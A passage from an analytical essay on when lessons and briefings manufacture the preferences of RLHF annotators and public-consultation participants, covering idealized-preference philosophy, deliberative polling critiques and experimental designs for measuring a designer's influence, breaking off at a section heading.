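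They considered whether the lessons had simply taught people more about the points. If so, one group's choices should have matched both rules better than the other groups' did. Instead, each group's choices matched its own rule best.

The defence is weaker for public values because nobody has set the goal beforehand. For example, annotators might compare two responses to a student who wants a chatbot to write an essay due tomorrow. One response writes the essay, and the other helps the student plan it. A designer could teach annotators to judge by how well the student's problem has been solved by the end of the conversation, which resembles the score rule, or by how the response affects the student for the rest of the term, which is closer to the regret rule.

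In the game, the two rules use the same points in different ways, and anyone who knows the points can apply either rule. But people haven't agreed on how many points a finished essay is worth, or how many learning to write one is worth. The designer wants to find out, among other things, how much the student's learning matters compared with meeting the deadline. Teaching annotators to judge only by the end of the conversation already gives learning a weight close to zero.

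Annotators may also have no underlying goal that the training leaves unchanged. If people construct their preferences while answering, a lesson in how to answer can become part of those preferences.

Training can also hide the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues list several signs of a genuine preference, including that it is stable over time and doesn't change with the wording of the question. Annotators who have learned a simple rule could show both signs by applying it every time, even if they would reject it after thinking it over.

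Training annotators isn't always wrong. Developers sometimes want them to apply a standard the company has already chosen, and teaching that standard is ordinary job training. But *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a 2022 Anthropic project that let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Teaching them a rule first would have defeated the purpose of letting them decide.

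### From a driving game to moral questions

The game shows that after a short lesson, people will follow a rule even if they have doubts about it. It doesn't show how easily they would do so on a moral question. People have no reason to defend their opinion of a van's route, whereas someone with firm views on abortion may ignore a lesson on how to rate answers about it. But most people have never thought about how one AI agent should negotiate with another, and they may welcome a rule.

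The lesson was also more forceful than most familiarization sessions. Participants practised with feedback on which choices were correct, and the final question reminded them of the rule. People at a deliberative poll hear several sides and aren't marked on their opinions. The study is therefore better evidence about training annotators than about briefing the public, although repeatedly telling people in a briefing to think about one consequence could have a similar but milder effect.

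Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language model training uses ratings of single responses, where the score and regret rules largely coincide. They expect their method to be more useful for models that carry out longer tasks.

Milder teaching can also change what people choose. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a video of a self-driving car overtaking safely and others a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen the safe video, but the effect was small, and neither group differed detectably from people who saw no video.

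This looks like a change driven by beliefs, since people who expect a car to make mistakes have good reason to want it to be careful. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people footage that represents how the car drives, and regard selective footage as manipulation. A designer can check a video against the car's driving record, but no similar record exists for checking how much a student's learning should count.

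The closest evidence on a value-laden task comes from *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), in which people labelled tweets as hate speech or offensive language using five versions of the same form. The version affected how many tweets they labelled as hateful or offensive, and how well models trained on those labels performed. The study didn't test a lesson, and the researchers couldn't determine why the versions produced different results, but it shows that a designer's choices can affect a model trained on people's answers to a question about values. The researchers also warn that a developer who uses only one version of the form will get a distorted picture of how well the model performs. Teaching every annotator the same rule creates the same problem, because a model can score well simply by learning the rule if the people who label the training and test data have had the same lesson.

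## When a changed answer counts as manufactured

When a lesson or briefing changes people's answers, the new answers are really theirs if they would accept the reasons for the change on reflection. Measuring how far the answers moved doesn't settle this, and philosophers, political scientists and sociologists disagree about what sort of reflection should count.

Helen thinks companies shouldn't be allowed to offer AI companions to adults. She expects companions to make lonely people lonelier, and she finds it degrading for a person to love a program. At a one-day session, she reads the survey from the two invented briefings on AI companions, which gives figures for loneliness and dependence. She hears a psychologist answer questions and watches a film about a widower who talks to his companion every evening. By the end of the afternoon, she thinks companies should be allowed to offer AI companions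 to adults.

Part of this change is belief-driven, because Helen now thinks companions relieve loneliness more often than she had expected. The rest looks weight-driven, because her worry that loving a program is degrading no longer mattered much to her after the film, even though nobody at the session had discussed whether it is.

### What Helen would want if she knew everything

The philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton start from the fact that people often want things because they are misinformed. In 1979 Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, without influence from prestige or loaded language. In 1986 Railton imagined a version of a person who knows everything relevant and reasons perfectly, and asked what that version would want the actual person to want. By this standard, Helen's new answer is sound if a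 fully informed Helen would also accept AI companions.

It isn't obvious why the informed answer should have more authority than the original one. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) discusses an objection from the philosopher David Enoch. Repairing a watch makes it more accurate because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. But if a preference is right simply because the person would have it if she were informed, there is no independent answer that information could bring her closer to.

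Sobel replies that information brings people closer to the facts about what they are choosing. A woman may long to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which is different from the one she would get. Similarly, Helen opposed AI companions as she imagined them. Sobel's relevant facts include what an option would feel like, so his argument supports showing Helen the film as well as the survey. It equally supports showing her a film about someone who couldn't stop using an AI companion.

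These theories are mainly about what is good for the person who has the preference, but Helen is deciding what strangers may use. She could know what the widower's evenings are like and still not know how much say she should have over them.

In 1994 Sobel himself raised a problem for full information, although he still considers informed desires the most plausible basis for a theory of well-being. He doubted that anyone could know what all of their possible lives would be like. For example, someone who has had many first kisses can't know what one would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone. To understand AI companions fully, Helen might have to know both what it is like to depend on one and what it is like never to have tried one.

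*Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of Sobel's 1994 article, sets out the possibilities for an adviser judging different lives. An adviser who hasn't lived any of them doesn't know what they are like. One who lives them in turn brings memories of the earlier lives into the later ones. One who forgets each life before starting the next may reach a different verdict each time.

Norlin (1995) reviews an article in which the philosopher Connie Rosati raises further objections. Rosati argued that a person may not care about the same things as her fully informed self. A blunt person's informed self, for example, would need empathy to understand how she hurts her friends, and the blunt person may lack that empathy. She would then have no more reason to follow her informed self's advice than someone who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate lover wants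 her to. Rosati also doubted that one informed self could appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of insensitivity. Anyone who could fully adopt either outlook might have no personality left with which to choose between them.

Norlin points out that these objections apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. Rosati might accept a theory that requires only what the person is capable of knowing. That requirement is also more realistic for a one-day session, but the designer then has to decide which facts Helen hears.

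The designer also decides the order in which people see the material. In his essay *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that two people could read the same books in different orders and end up with different values. If Helen had first heard from a man who grieved when a company changed his AI companion's personality, she might have seen the widower in the film as someone about to be hurt again.

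Carlsmith also imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, even though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it and a revelation afterwards. The film could work the same way on Helen, so checking its accuracy wouldn't settle whether it helped her see something or merely changed her.

Sobel describes a careful ice cream tasting in which people try the flavours in different orders so that the first doesn't distort their opinion of the next. Organisers could partly address the problem in the same way, by showing the film before the survey to some participants and after it to others. If the order made no difference, they could worry less about it. If it did, they could use a suggestion from the discussion of Sobel's article that when some informed versions of a person choose one option and others choose another,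 perhaps neither is better for her. They could then record that Helen's view depends on the order, instead of reporting whichever answer she happened to reach.

Experience can change people's preferences as well as inform them. Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* considers a person who would prefer whichever of two lives they ended up living, and another who would always prefer the life they didn't choose. Suppose people who use AI companions for a year come to value them, while those who don't still find them sad. Letting Helen try one for a few weeks would give her better information, but it might also create the approval that the organisers then record.

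### A fair hearing, and the people who missed it

The political scientist James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, sets a more practical standard. For their views to count as considered, people need good conditions, including accurate information, balanced arguments and a group willing to weigh those arguments on their merits, but they don't need to know everything. Helen's change meets this standard if she fairly considered the case against AI companions and still decided to allow them.

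The designers balanced benefits against risks and addressed Helen's worry about loneliness, but they left out her worry that loving a program is degrading. Asking participants for their reasons beforehand would help organisers catch such omissions. If someone had argued with Helen about the second worry and persuaded her that it was mistaken, her final answer would be the same but much better founded.

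The philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection applies even to a perfectly balanced session. Organisers choose participants to resemble the public, but the more the session changes their minds, the less they resemble it. At Meta's forum, for example, American participants turned against the secret use of past conversations. A company that follows the participants' new answer may overrule a majority of people who weren't there. It then expects what Lafont calls "blind deference" from those people, because they have to accept conclusions they haven't reached themselves and may disagree with.

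Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, compares treating participants as "citizen-representatives" to the populist idea that a leader embodies the people. Someone who opposes AI companions for Helen's original reasons could fairly say that she represented him in the morning but no longer did by the evening.

Fishkin replies that the result shows what the public would think under good conditions. He thinks ordinary polls mostly collect impressions of headlines from people who have paid little attention, so a government that follows them isn't following a considered public will either. He would rather involve many more people in deliberation. He accepts that his plan is elaborate and expensive, but thinks the only practical obstacle is a lack of political will.

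This is a good answer to the charge that participants are unrepresentative, as long as there is one thing the public would think under good conditions. If two equally balanced sessions reached opposite conclusions about AI companions, neither group of organisers could claim to have found what the public would think. Involving the whole country wouldn't solve this problem if everyone received the same briefing.

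Lafont doesn't reject these forums altogether. She proposes that minorities use a forum's considered opinion to challenge an established majority (*Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics*, 2024, a blog post that reproduces passages from her book). In Helen's case, the organisers could publish the reasons that changed participants' minds and let everyone else judge them. A reader who learned that the film had simply made Helen forget about degradation could then ignore her change of mind. Readers would lose that chance if a company turned her answer directly into a rule.

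### The public that a session produces

Sociologists of science have questioned why organisers think people need teaching. Brian Wynne criticised the deficit model, the assumption that people distrust a technology because they lack information and will accept it once someone explains it. He studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from Chernobyl reached their hills in 1986. Government scientists first expected restrictions on selling sheep to last a few weeks. They based this on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay soils, but the farmers' land was acidic and peaty, and the restrictions continued for years. The farmers distrusted the scientists partly because the scientists had ignored what the farmers knew about their land and animals.

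Helen may also know something the organisers don't. She might run a day centre for older people and have noticed that some stop coming once they have a device to talk to at home. A designer who sees her opposition as ignorance will explain the survey to her without asking about the day centre. If she then changes her mind, the designer may count that as learning, even though they would have counted a change in the other direction as confusion.

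In 2007, Javier Lezaun and Linda Soneryd extended this criticism to consultation itself. They argued that methods such as focus groups and public forums, which they called "technologies of elicitation", help produce the public whose opinion they are supposed to collect. One of their examples was *GM Nation?*, the British government's 2003 debate on genetically modified crops. Its organisers held open meetings, which attracted campaigners, but also ran separate groups for people who hadn't been involved in the issue. Lezaun and Soneryd saw that organisers value participants whose views can still change. Helen suits such an exercise well, but a campaigner against AI companions might seem too biased to take part, even if she has thought about them for longer than any of the participants.

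Teaching doesn't always make people more accepting. Britons who looked into genetically modified crops more deeply tended to become more worried about them. The criticism also applies to surveys without teaching, since somebody still has to choose the questions and whom to ask, so we can't use it to distinguish a manufactured answer from a genuine one.

It is more useful for identifying choices that participants are never offered. The session asked Helen only whether to allow or ban AI companions. She might have preferred to discuss why so many people are lonely, or whether to pay for more day centres. If so, neither of her recorded answers expresses what she most wanted to say, and the question distorted her view more than the film did.

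### Teaching as a service

Some researchers think the greater mistake is to withhold help from people who need it to form a preference. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue this about AI shopping assistants in *Beyond expert users*. A new hiker may not know that a boot's tread depth affects which ground it is safe on. Asking her what depth she wants won't help until somebody explains why it matters.

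The researchers use an economic theory that sorts a product's features by what people need in order to judge them. People can usually state a preference about price or size as soon as someone asks. For other features, they need to see examples before they know what they like. Some features require a technical explanation, such as those that distinguish two similar fabrics.

To test this, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, including price, neckline and material. For each feature, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation. Different people needed help with different features, which suggests that giving everyone the same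 briefing is inefficient.

These results show that unsure people will usually answer after receiving help, but not that they formed a preference worth acting on. Saracay and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't blank. Everyone who asked for help received it, so there is no comparison group of unsure people who only heard the question again. Some answers could be non-attitudes from people who felt they ought to say something by then. The study also didn't test whether different examples would have led to different preferences.

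Saracay and colleagues then built simulated shoppers to test AI assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it knew all of a shopper's preferences from the start. When it had to help the shopper develop those preferences over five turns of conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. Assistants often failed to teach shoppers enough to recognise the item they wanted.

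But this test assumes that every shopper starts with a target item whose features are the ones the shopper prefers. It also assumes that preferences never change once formed, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. Because an assistant in this test can fail to bring out a preference but can't plant a wrong one, the test measures how well an assistant helps people discover preferences and can't detect manufacturing.

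The argument that teaching is a service is strongest for people who are undecided, such as those at Meta's forum who first answered that they didn't know. It is weaker for Helen, who arrived with a view and two reasons for it. Her answer may also become a rule for other people, while a shopper who regrets her sweater can return it.

### What the answers are for

How much teaching is acceptable also depends on what the designer wants from the answers. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designer's own judgement, providing evidence about something the designer doesn't know, and exercising authority of their own. He doesn't discuss public briefings, but his distinction helps explain when a briefing would be a problem.

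Annotators who extend the designer's judgement apply it to cases the designer has no time to consider. OpenAI researchers said of their 2022 InstructGPT project that "we are aligning to our preferences". They chose annotators partly by whether the annotators agreed with them at least 75% of the time. If Helen had this job at a company that allows AI companions, the company could teach her its rules and correct her mistakes. Her answers would be manufactured in a sense, but this would be harmless as long as nobody presented them as her own opinion.

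If annotators provide evidence, the right teaching depends on what the evidence is about. On a factual question, such as whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a medicine, it makes sense to choose people with relevant knowledge, and accurate teaching should help. But if a company wants to know how many people find AI companions offensive, teaching spoils the evidence, because Helen's view after the session is no longer a good guide to what people who didn't attend think, even if it is better informed.

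Annotators with authority help decide the matter, and their decision counts because of who they are, not because it is correct. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. He thinks they can have this authority only if they are a random or representative group and the designer agrees to give it to them. Legislators receive briefings too, so teaching annotators doesn't automatically undermine their authority. But legislators can usually call other witnesses and question how officials have presented an issue. Helen's claim to authority would be stronger if participants could do the same.

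Coyne argues that a designer can't consistently treat annotators as having authority while using them to extend the designer's own judgement. Choosing people who agree with the designer, training them with worked examples and overruling them when they disagree all take away the independence their authority depends on. A briefing from a company that chooses every expert and example could have a similar effect on participants, even if it never tells them what to answer.

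Coyne recommends separating tasks that call for different roles. Researchers can supply evidence on whether AI companions reduce loneliness, which is a factual question. But reasonable people persistently disagree about whether adults should be free to use them, so his approach would leave that question either to the company's own judgement or to people with real authority. He favours the latter when the question is politically controversial. In the session, Helen was asked for a single answer to both the factual question and the moral one.

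Coyne also warns that a company may say other people are deciding while it keeps most of the control, which can make it appear less responsible for any harm. If Helen's organisers choose what she learns, adopt her answer only when they like it, and later defend AI companions as the public's choice, they have shifted responsibility to her without giving her the power to decide. OpenAI was more open about this in its 2025 exercise, since it said that its own reviewers had decided which proposals to adopt, so in Coyne's terms the participants supplied evidence.

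### Four tests that can disagree

These standards suggest four questions about any changed answer.

**Were the claims true?** This question covers the overall impression as well as each sentence. The film may be accurate about one widower and still mislead Helen about most users' experiences.

**Would the person endorse the change after learning how it came about?** The organisers could tell Helen who chose the film, what the session left out and how other people reacted to different material. She might say the widower taught her something, or realise that she had forgotten an objection she still holds.

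**Would an equally accurate rival briefing have produced the same change?** Another competent team, perhaps including opponents of AI companions, could prepare its own briefing. Organisers can then compare groups given different briefings, but they can't run the test on Helen alone because she can have only one first briefing.

**Does the change last?** The organisers could ask Helen again a few weeks later, when the film is no longer fresh in her mind.

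The results depend on why Helen changed her mind. The table gives the most likely results for five possible explanations.

| Why Helen changed her mind | True claims? | Endorsed? | Same after rival briefing? | Lasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She learned that companions often relieve loneliness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She learned this, but later forgot the evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The film made her forget her worry about degradation | Yes | No | No | No |
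| The film permanently changed what she values | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The briefing falsely claimed that users never find it hard to stop | No | No | No | Until someone corrects it |

Whether a changed answer lasts is the weakest of the four tests. A false belief can last for years if nobody corrects it. A person may also have good reasons for a new view, then forget them and return to her old one. Still, a change that fades quickly is a warning to a developer.

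A briefing must be true, but a true briefing can still fail the other tests because its designer chooses which true claims to include. The rival test can detect this selection, but a good briefing can also fail it. If the rival team leaves out the survey, people may reach a different answer because they know less. Both teams therefore need to include the important facts and get them right, but people who disagree about AI companions will probably disagree about which facts are important.

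The endorsement test is easy to pass for the wrong reasons. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash a person into new values could probably also make that person approve of the brainwashing. Wu's experiment with swapped choices also showed that people sometimes defend answers they never gave. The test is more demanding if Helen sees the rival briefing before she decides whether to endorse her change. It also helps to ask her before the session whether she would be happy to form her opinion this way, although she may not know enough yet to judge.

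The hardest conflict is between endorsement and the rival briefing. Suppose people who attend one session come to accept AI companions, people who attend the other continue to oppose them, and both groups stand by their answers after learning everything about how they reached them. A preference is manufactured if it comes from the designer's choices and the person wouldn't accept the reasons for it on reflection. These answers meet only the first condition, so they aren't manufactured. Helen is entitled to keep hers and vote accordingly.

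But a developer can't treat either answer as what the public wants, because a different competent team would have reported the opposite. The developer could publish both results and take responsibility for its own decision, or let individual adults choose whether to use a companion. Letting adults choose isn't neutral, since it gives nothing to people who would ban companions and gives people who accept them what they want.

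## How designers can measure their own influence

A designer who runs only one version of a session can't tell how much the result depends on their own choices. To find out, they have to run several versions and randomly assign participants to them.

Suppose a company asks the public whether its chatbot should alert a parent when a teenager seems likely to harm themselves. Without any teaching, 50% of people support the rule. Two organisations each write an accurate briefing. A child-safety charity that wants the rule writes briefing A, which focuses on parents who found out too late. A youth privacy group that opposes the rule writes briefing B, which focuses on teenagers who would stop confiding in anyone. Support is 62% after briefing A and 44% after briefing B.

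### Random assignment to teaching or none

The simplest measurement compares people who get a briefing with people who don't. After everyone agrees to take part, a computer randomly assigns each person to a group. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If 62% of the briefed group and 50% of the other group support a rule, either the briefing or chance must have caused the 12-point gap.

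Poor attendance can spoil this comparison. Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), warn that dropping the no-shows biases the taught group "in the direction of the conscientious and healthy". They recommend comparing everyone assigned to the teaching, whether or not they attended, with everyone assigned to none. The table shows why, using a hypothetical case in which only 60% of the people assigned to briefing A attend, and those who attend already liked the rule more than the others did.

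| Assigned to briefing A | Share of the group | Support if nobody had taught them | Support afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended | 60% | 55% | 75% |
| Didn't attend | 40% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 62% |

The briefing raised support among the people who attended by 20 points. A designer who compares them with the untaught group gets 25 points (75 − 50), because attendees were already more supportive before the briefing. Comparing everyone assigned to the briefing, whether or not they attended, with the untaught group gives 12 points, which is the effect of offering the briefing. Dividing 12 by the 60% who attended gives the 20-point effect on attendees, as long as the invitation alone changed nobody's answer.

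That last condition may not hold. Campbell and Stanley point out that an invitation can itself have an effect, and many people tried a chatbot after being invited to Meta's 2023 forum. The Norwegian poll avoided the problem by giving its control group a day on another subject.

Counting people by the group they were assigned to also means surveying those who did not attend. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) states that people were assigned at random at Meta's forum, but the organisers lost part of the benefit of random assignment because they did not survey the people who stayed away.

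In the rest of the example, everyone attends.

### Whether the first survey changes the answers

Many designers survey people both before and after the teaching, and the first survey may influence answers to the second. Campbell and Stanley imagine an audience watching *Gentleman's Agreement*, a film against antisemitism, right after taking a 100-question test about their attitudes to Jews. Without the test, some might have enjoyed the love story and hardly noticed the message.

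The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a way to check for this in 1949. His four-group design randomly assigns people to teaching or none, and also to a first survey or none. Everyone answers the final survey. The results for briefing A might look like this:

| | Briefing A | No briefing | Effect of the briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered a first survey | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
| No first survey | 56% | 50% | 6 points |

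The first survey made no difference by itself, since support in the untaught groups is 50% with or without it. But it doubled the effect of the briefing, perhaps because people who had already voted on the rule read the briefing with the question in mind. A company that wants to know how the briefing would affect people who hadn't taken a survey should use the 6-point effect measured without the first survey.

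This pattern is possible but seems to be unusual. In the studies that Campbell and Stanley reviewed, a first survey either made no difference or weakened the effect of the teaching. The content of the survey matters too. In an experiment with 119 students, reported in *Pretesting as determinant of attitude change in evaluation research* (1979), a first survey of mostly negative statements about a type of textbook distorted the students' later answers. A first survey on the parent rule should therefore include as many statements for the rule as against it.

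The four-group design can't reveal a fault in the final survey, such as a slanted question, because all four groups answer it. Campbell and Stanley also doubt that the design is always worth the "more than double effort".

### Rival briefings

A team that used only briefing A would report that teaching raised support by 12 points, and might well conclude that people like the rule more once they understand it. With only briefing B, the team would report a 6-point drop and could conclude the opposite.

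Designers can measure their influence by randomly assigning people to briefing A, briefing B or no briefing. Support for the rule differs by 18 points between the two briefings, enough to turn a majority for it into a majority against it. Looking only at the average of the two briefings would hide this effect, because average support is 53%, just 3 points above the untaught group.

For the comparison to be fair, the two groups must differ only in what the designers are testing. Each side can check the other's facts, and both briefings should be about the same length and in the same format. The final questions must be identical, so this test can't measure their influence. To test more of the session, each side could also choose its own experts and examples.

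Suppose there are 390 people in each group. A direct comparison of the two taught groups shows an 18-point gap that chance could hardly explain. A careless designer might instead report that briefing A influences people and briefing B doesn't, because the 12-point rise after A is statistically significant and the 6-point fall after B isn't. Campbell and Stanley call this kind of reasoning a common mistake because it omits the direct comparison.

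The 18 points may overstate designer influence as defined here, since two competent designers trying to be fair would probably write more similar briefings than two campaign groups would. They may also understate it, because if neither side mentions that the chatbot often mistakes song lyrics for a cry for help, the comparison won't show how much that fact would have changed the vote. Adding more teams would help with both problems. If five teams' briefings led to support of 62%, 58%, 55%, 51% and 44%, the standard deviation would be about 7 points, which is a better guide to how far support after a typical briefing differs from the average. Some of that spread would still come from chance differences between the groups reading the briefings.

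### Who gives the same answer after either briefing

The company still has to decide what to do with the two figures, 62% and 44%. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, propose looking for the people whose answer doesn't depend on which briefing they read. Nobody in the experiment reads both briefings before answering, so the company can't identify these people individually, but it can work out how many there are.

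Suppose each briefing pushes people only in its own direction. Someone who supports the rule even after briefing B, which argues against it, would also have supported it after briefing A. So the 44% who support it after B would support it either way. Similarly, the 38% who oppose it after A would oppose it either way. Random assignment lets the company apply both figures to the whole sample:

| After briefing A | After briefing B | Share of people |
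|---|---|---|
| Support | Support | 44% |
| Oppose | Oppose | 38% |
| Support | Oppose | 18% |
| Oppose | Support | 0%, by assumption |

Goldin and Reck call the people in the first two rows consistent. These people make up 82% of the total, and 44/82 of them, or about 54%, support the rule.

Goldin and Reck give an example about privacy. Suppose 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Then 40% agree either way, 35% refuse either way, and 25% go along with the default. Among the consistent customers, 40/75, or about 53%, want to share their data.

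The method rests on four assumptions:

- People end up in one group or the other by chance.
- Each briefing pushes people only in its own direction, if it moves them at all.
- People who would give the same answer after either briefing really do prefer that answer.
- What people prefer doesn't depend on which briefing they read.

Random assignment satisfies the first assumption, but the assumption about direction is less safe. Some people may find the charity's briefing so heavy-handed that they turn against the rule. Kahan and colleagues found that the same two paragraphs on nanotechnology moved different groups in opposite directions. Suppose 10% of people would oppose the rule after briefing A and support it after B. Excluding them leaves 34% who support it either way and 28% who oppose it either way, so support among consistent respondents rises from 54% to 55%. If 20% react this way,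 it rises to 57%. Goldin and Reck show that ignoring such people always pulls the estimate towards 50%, so the true figure here is at least 54%.

The assumption about consistent answers fails when both briefings lead people into the same mistake. If neither briefing mentions the song lyrics, some people may support the rule after either one but oppose it once they hear about the lyrics. The calculation would count their support as a real preference.

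The last assumption is the hardest to apply to briefings. Goldin and Reck developed the method for influences that shouldn't matter to people, such as which option is the default. They don't count choosing hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer as a framing effect, because the season gives people a reason to want something different. A briefing can also give people a reason to want something different. If briefing A includes a trial of the alerts that briefing B leaves out, some of the 18% may have changed their answers because they learned something. The method is therefore most useful when both briefings contain the same important facts and differ mainly in emphasis.

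#### The missing 18%

Even if all four assumptions hold, the experiment doesn't show what the remaining 18% want. These people support the rule if they read A and oppose it if they read B. Support in the whole sample could be anywhere from 44%, if none of them would want the rule on reflection, to 62%, if all of them would. The experiment can't narrow this range, so the company can't say whether most people want the rule.

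The company shouldn't assume that the 18% would divide like everyone else. People may go along with a briefing because they have never had a teenager in the house, and that inexperience could also affect what they would want. Without the assumption about direction, support in the whole sample could be anywhere from 6% to 100%, a range so wide that it is almost useless. Goldin and Reck show that most people could prefer one option even though most choose the other in every version.

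In *The analysis of survey data with framing effects* (2018), a companion paper, Goldin and Reck argue that giving each briefing to half of the participants and pooling their answers "generally does not identify a useful parameter", although it may seem fairer. For the parent rule, the pooled figure of 53% happens to be close to the 54% support among consistent people. But suppose another rule has 90% support after one briefing and 50% after the other. The pooled figure is 70%, while support among consistent people is 50/60, or 83%. If the company adopts only rules with at least 75% support, it would reject this rule based on the pooled figure but adopt it based on support among consistent people.

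Learning more about the 18% requires more data and another assumption. The company could compare people of the same age, education and experience with chatbots, and assume that those whose answers depend on the briefing want the same things as similar people whose answers don't. This assumption would be reasonable if the comparison covered everything that affects both a person's views and how easily a briefing changes their answers, but nobody can be sure that it does.

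Goldin and Reck also suggest changing how easily people are influenced without changing what they want. For example, the company could give a random half of participants an extra hour to think. Suppose 58% of that half support the rule after briefing A and 50% after briefing B. Then 50% support it and 42% oppose it whichever briefing they get, up from 44% and 38%. The share whose answers depend on the briefing has fallen from 18% to 8%, with 6 points going to support and 4 to opposition, so support in the whole sample must be between 50% and 58%. This works only if the hour helped people see what they already wanted. If they formed new preferences during that hour, the calculation combines two different sets of preferences.

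Giving everyone both briefings would identify the people who switch, but the first briefing may affect how people read the second. Designers could instead accept that people whose answers depend on the briefing have no settled preference to find, a view Goldin and Reck connect with Fischhoff's work. The final answer would then be 54%, but a company that reports this figure should also say that it leaves out nearly one person in five.

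### How many people it takes

The main obstacle to measuring designer influence is the number of participants. To compare two groups, a designer needs roughly this many people in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the typical level of support and d is the smallest gap the designer wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d (80% power). With support near 50%, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,570 people in each group, or 4,710 for two briefings and an untaught group.

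Because the formula squares d, halving the gap quadruples the number of people needed. With 390 people in each group, about the size of the national samples at Meta's forum, a designer can reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. Detecting an 18-point gap takes about 120 people in each group, while detecting the average shift of 3 points would take about 4,360 in each of two equal groups.

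The four-group design needs even more people, because it measures the difference between two effects. To detect a difference between a briefing effect of 12 points with a first survey and 6 points without one, the designer would need about 2,180 people in each group, or around 8,700 altogether. Few organisers could afford this, so most will have to rely on what other researchers have found about first surveys.

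Small-group discussion also increases the number of participants needed. People who spend a day in the same group influence one another, so ten of them provide less information than ten people who never met. Campbell and Stanley make this point about school classes and recommend treating each class's average as a single observation. If the correlation between members' answers is 0.05 and each group has ten members, the study needs about 2,280 people instead of 1,570.

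A designer with 1,200 participants can split them into two groups that get different briefings and one untaught group, with 400 people in each, and detect gaps of about 10 points. Leaving out the untaught group allows two groups of 600, which can detect gaps of about 8 points. The untaught group shows whether teaching changes answers at all, but the comparison between the two briefings measures the designer's influence, so a small exercise should probably assign everyone to one of the briefings. Campbell and Stanley note that comparing two treatments is much easier than measuring the absolute effect of either. Both briefed groups have received an invitation and attended a session, so those things can't explain a gap between them.

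#### What a first survey saves

Surveying the same people before and after the session can greatly reduce the number of people needed. Much of the noise in the comparison comes from differences in how much people liked the rule before the session. The first survey measures these differences, so the designer can adjust for them. If r is the correlation between people's first and final answers, the adjustment multiplies the number needed by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, the 1,570 people in each group become about 800.

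Adjusting for each person's first answer works better than subtracting it, which is what difference in differences does. Subtraction multiplies the number of people needed by 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between first and second answers. When r is 0.5, subtraction doesn't reduce that number at all, while adjustment reduces it by a quarter. Campbell and Stanley prefer adjustment to subtraction in most cases.

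Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six experiments and found no sign that a first survey changed the measured effects. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this again with 13,163 Americans. In one experiment, some participants learned that foreign aid is about 1% of the federal budget, and in another, the question referred to either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". Across the experiments, asking people for their views beforehand made the effects slightly but consistently smaller. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking beforehand in most cases, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the small error.

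People surveyed before a briefing may stick to their first answer afterward to seem consistent. This makes the briefing look less influential than it would be with people who hadn't already answered, which is an error in the designer's favor when designers measure their own influence. The bias may be slight, but it matters most in very large studies, because adding participants reduces chance errors without reducing the bias. A compromise is to survey most participants before the briefing and a random minority only afterward.

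A first survey can also reduce participation. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the promised gains depend on keeping the same number of participants. If the correlation is 0.5, the survey lets a study use a quarter fewer participants, so losing a quarter of them would cancel the benefit. The loss is more harmful if one group drops out faster than another after the teaching, because the groups may then no longer be comparable.

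### Checks on why the answers changed

Rival briefings can show that the choice of briefing moved the vote by 18 points, but not how. Some checks that take less work help explain the gap.

#### Separate questions on beliefs and priorities

After the vote, the designer can ask people what they believe and what matters to them, to separate change driven by beliefs from change driven by how much weight people give each concern. For the parent rule, the designer might ask how many alerts out of 100 would be false alarms, and ask people to rate how bad a false alarm would be and how bad it would be to miss a teenager in danger.

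Suppose people who read briefing A expect 10 false alarms and people who read B expect 40. Different beliefs may explain much of the gap between the values they report, and the company can compare both numbers with the results of a trial. If both groups expect 25 but those who read B consider a false alarm much worse, the briefings' emphasis is a more likely explanation. If so, correcting a fact won't close the gap.

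These questions can miss the belief that determined someone's vote. A person might oppose the rule because she thinks an abusive parent would receive the alert, and a question about false alarms won't reveal this. People may also adjust their reported beliefs to fit the vote they have cast. Asking about beliefs before the vote avoids that, but it brings the considerations in the questions to mind. The designer can randomise the order to see whether it affects the answers.

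#### Trying to please the organisers

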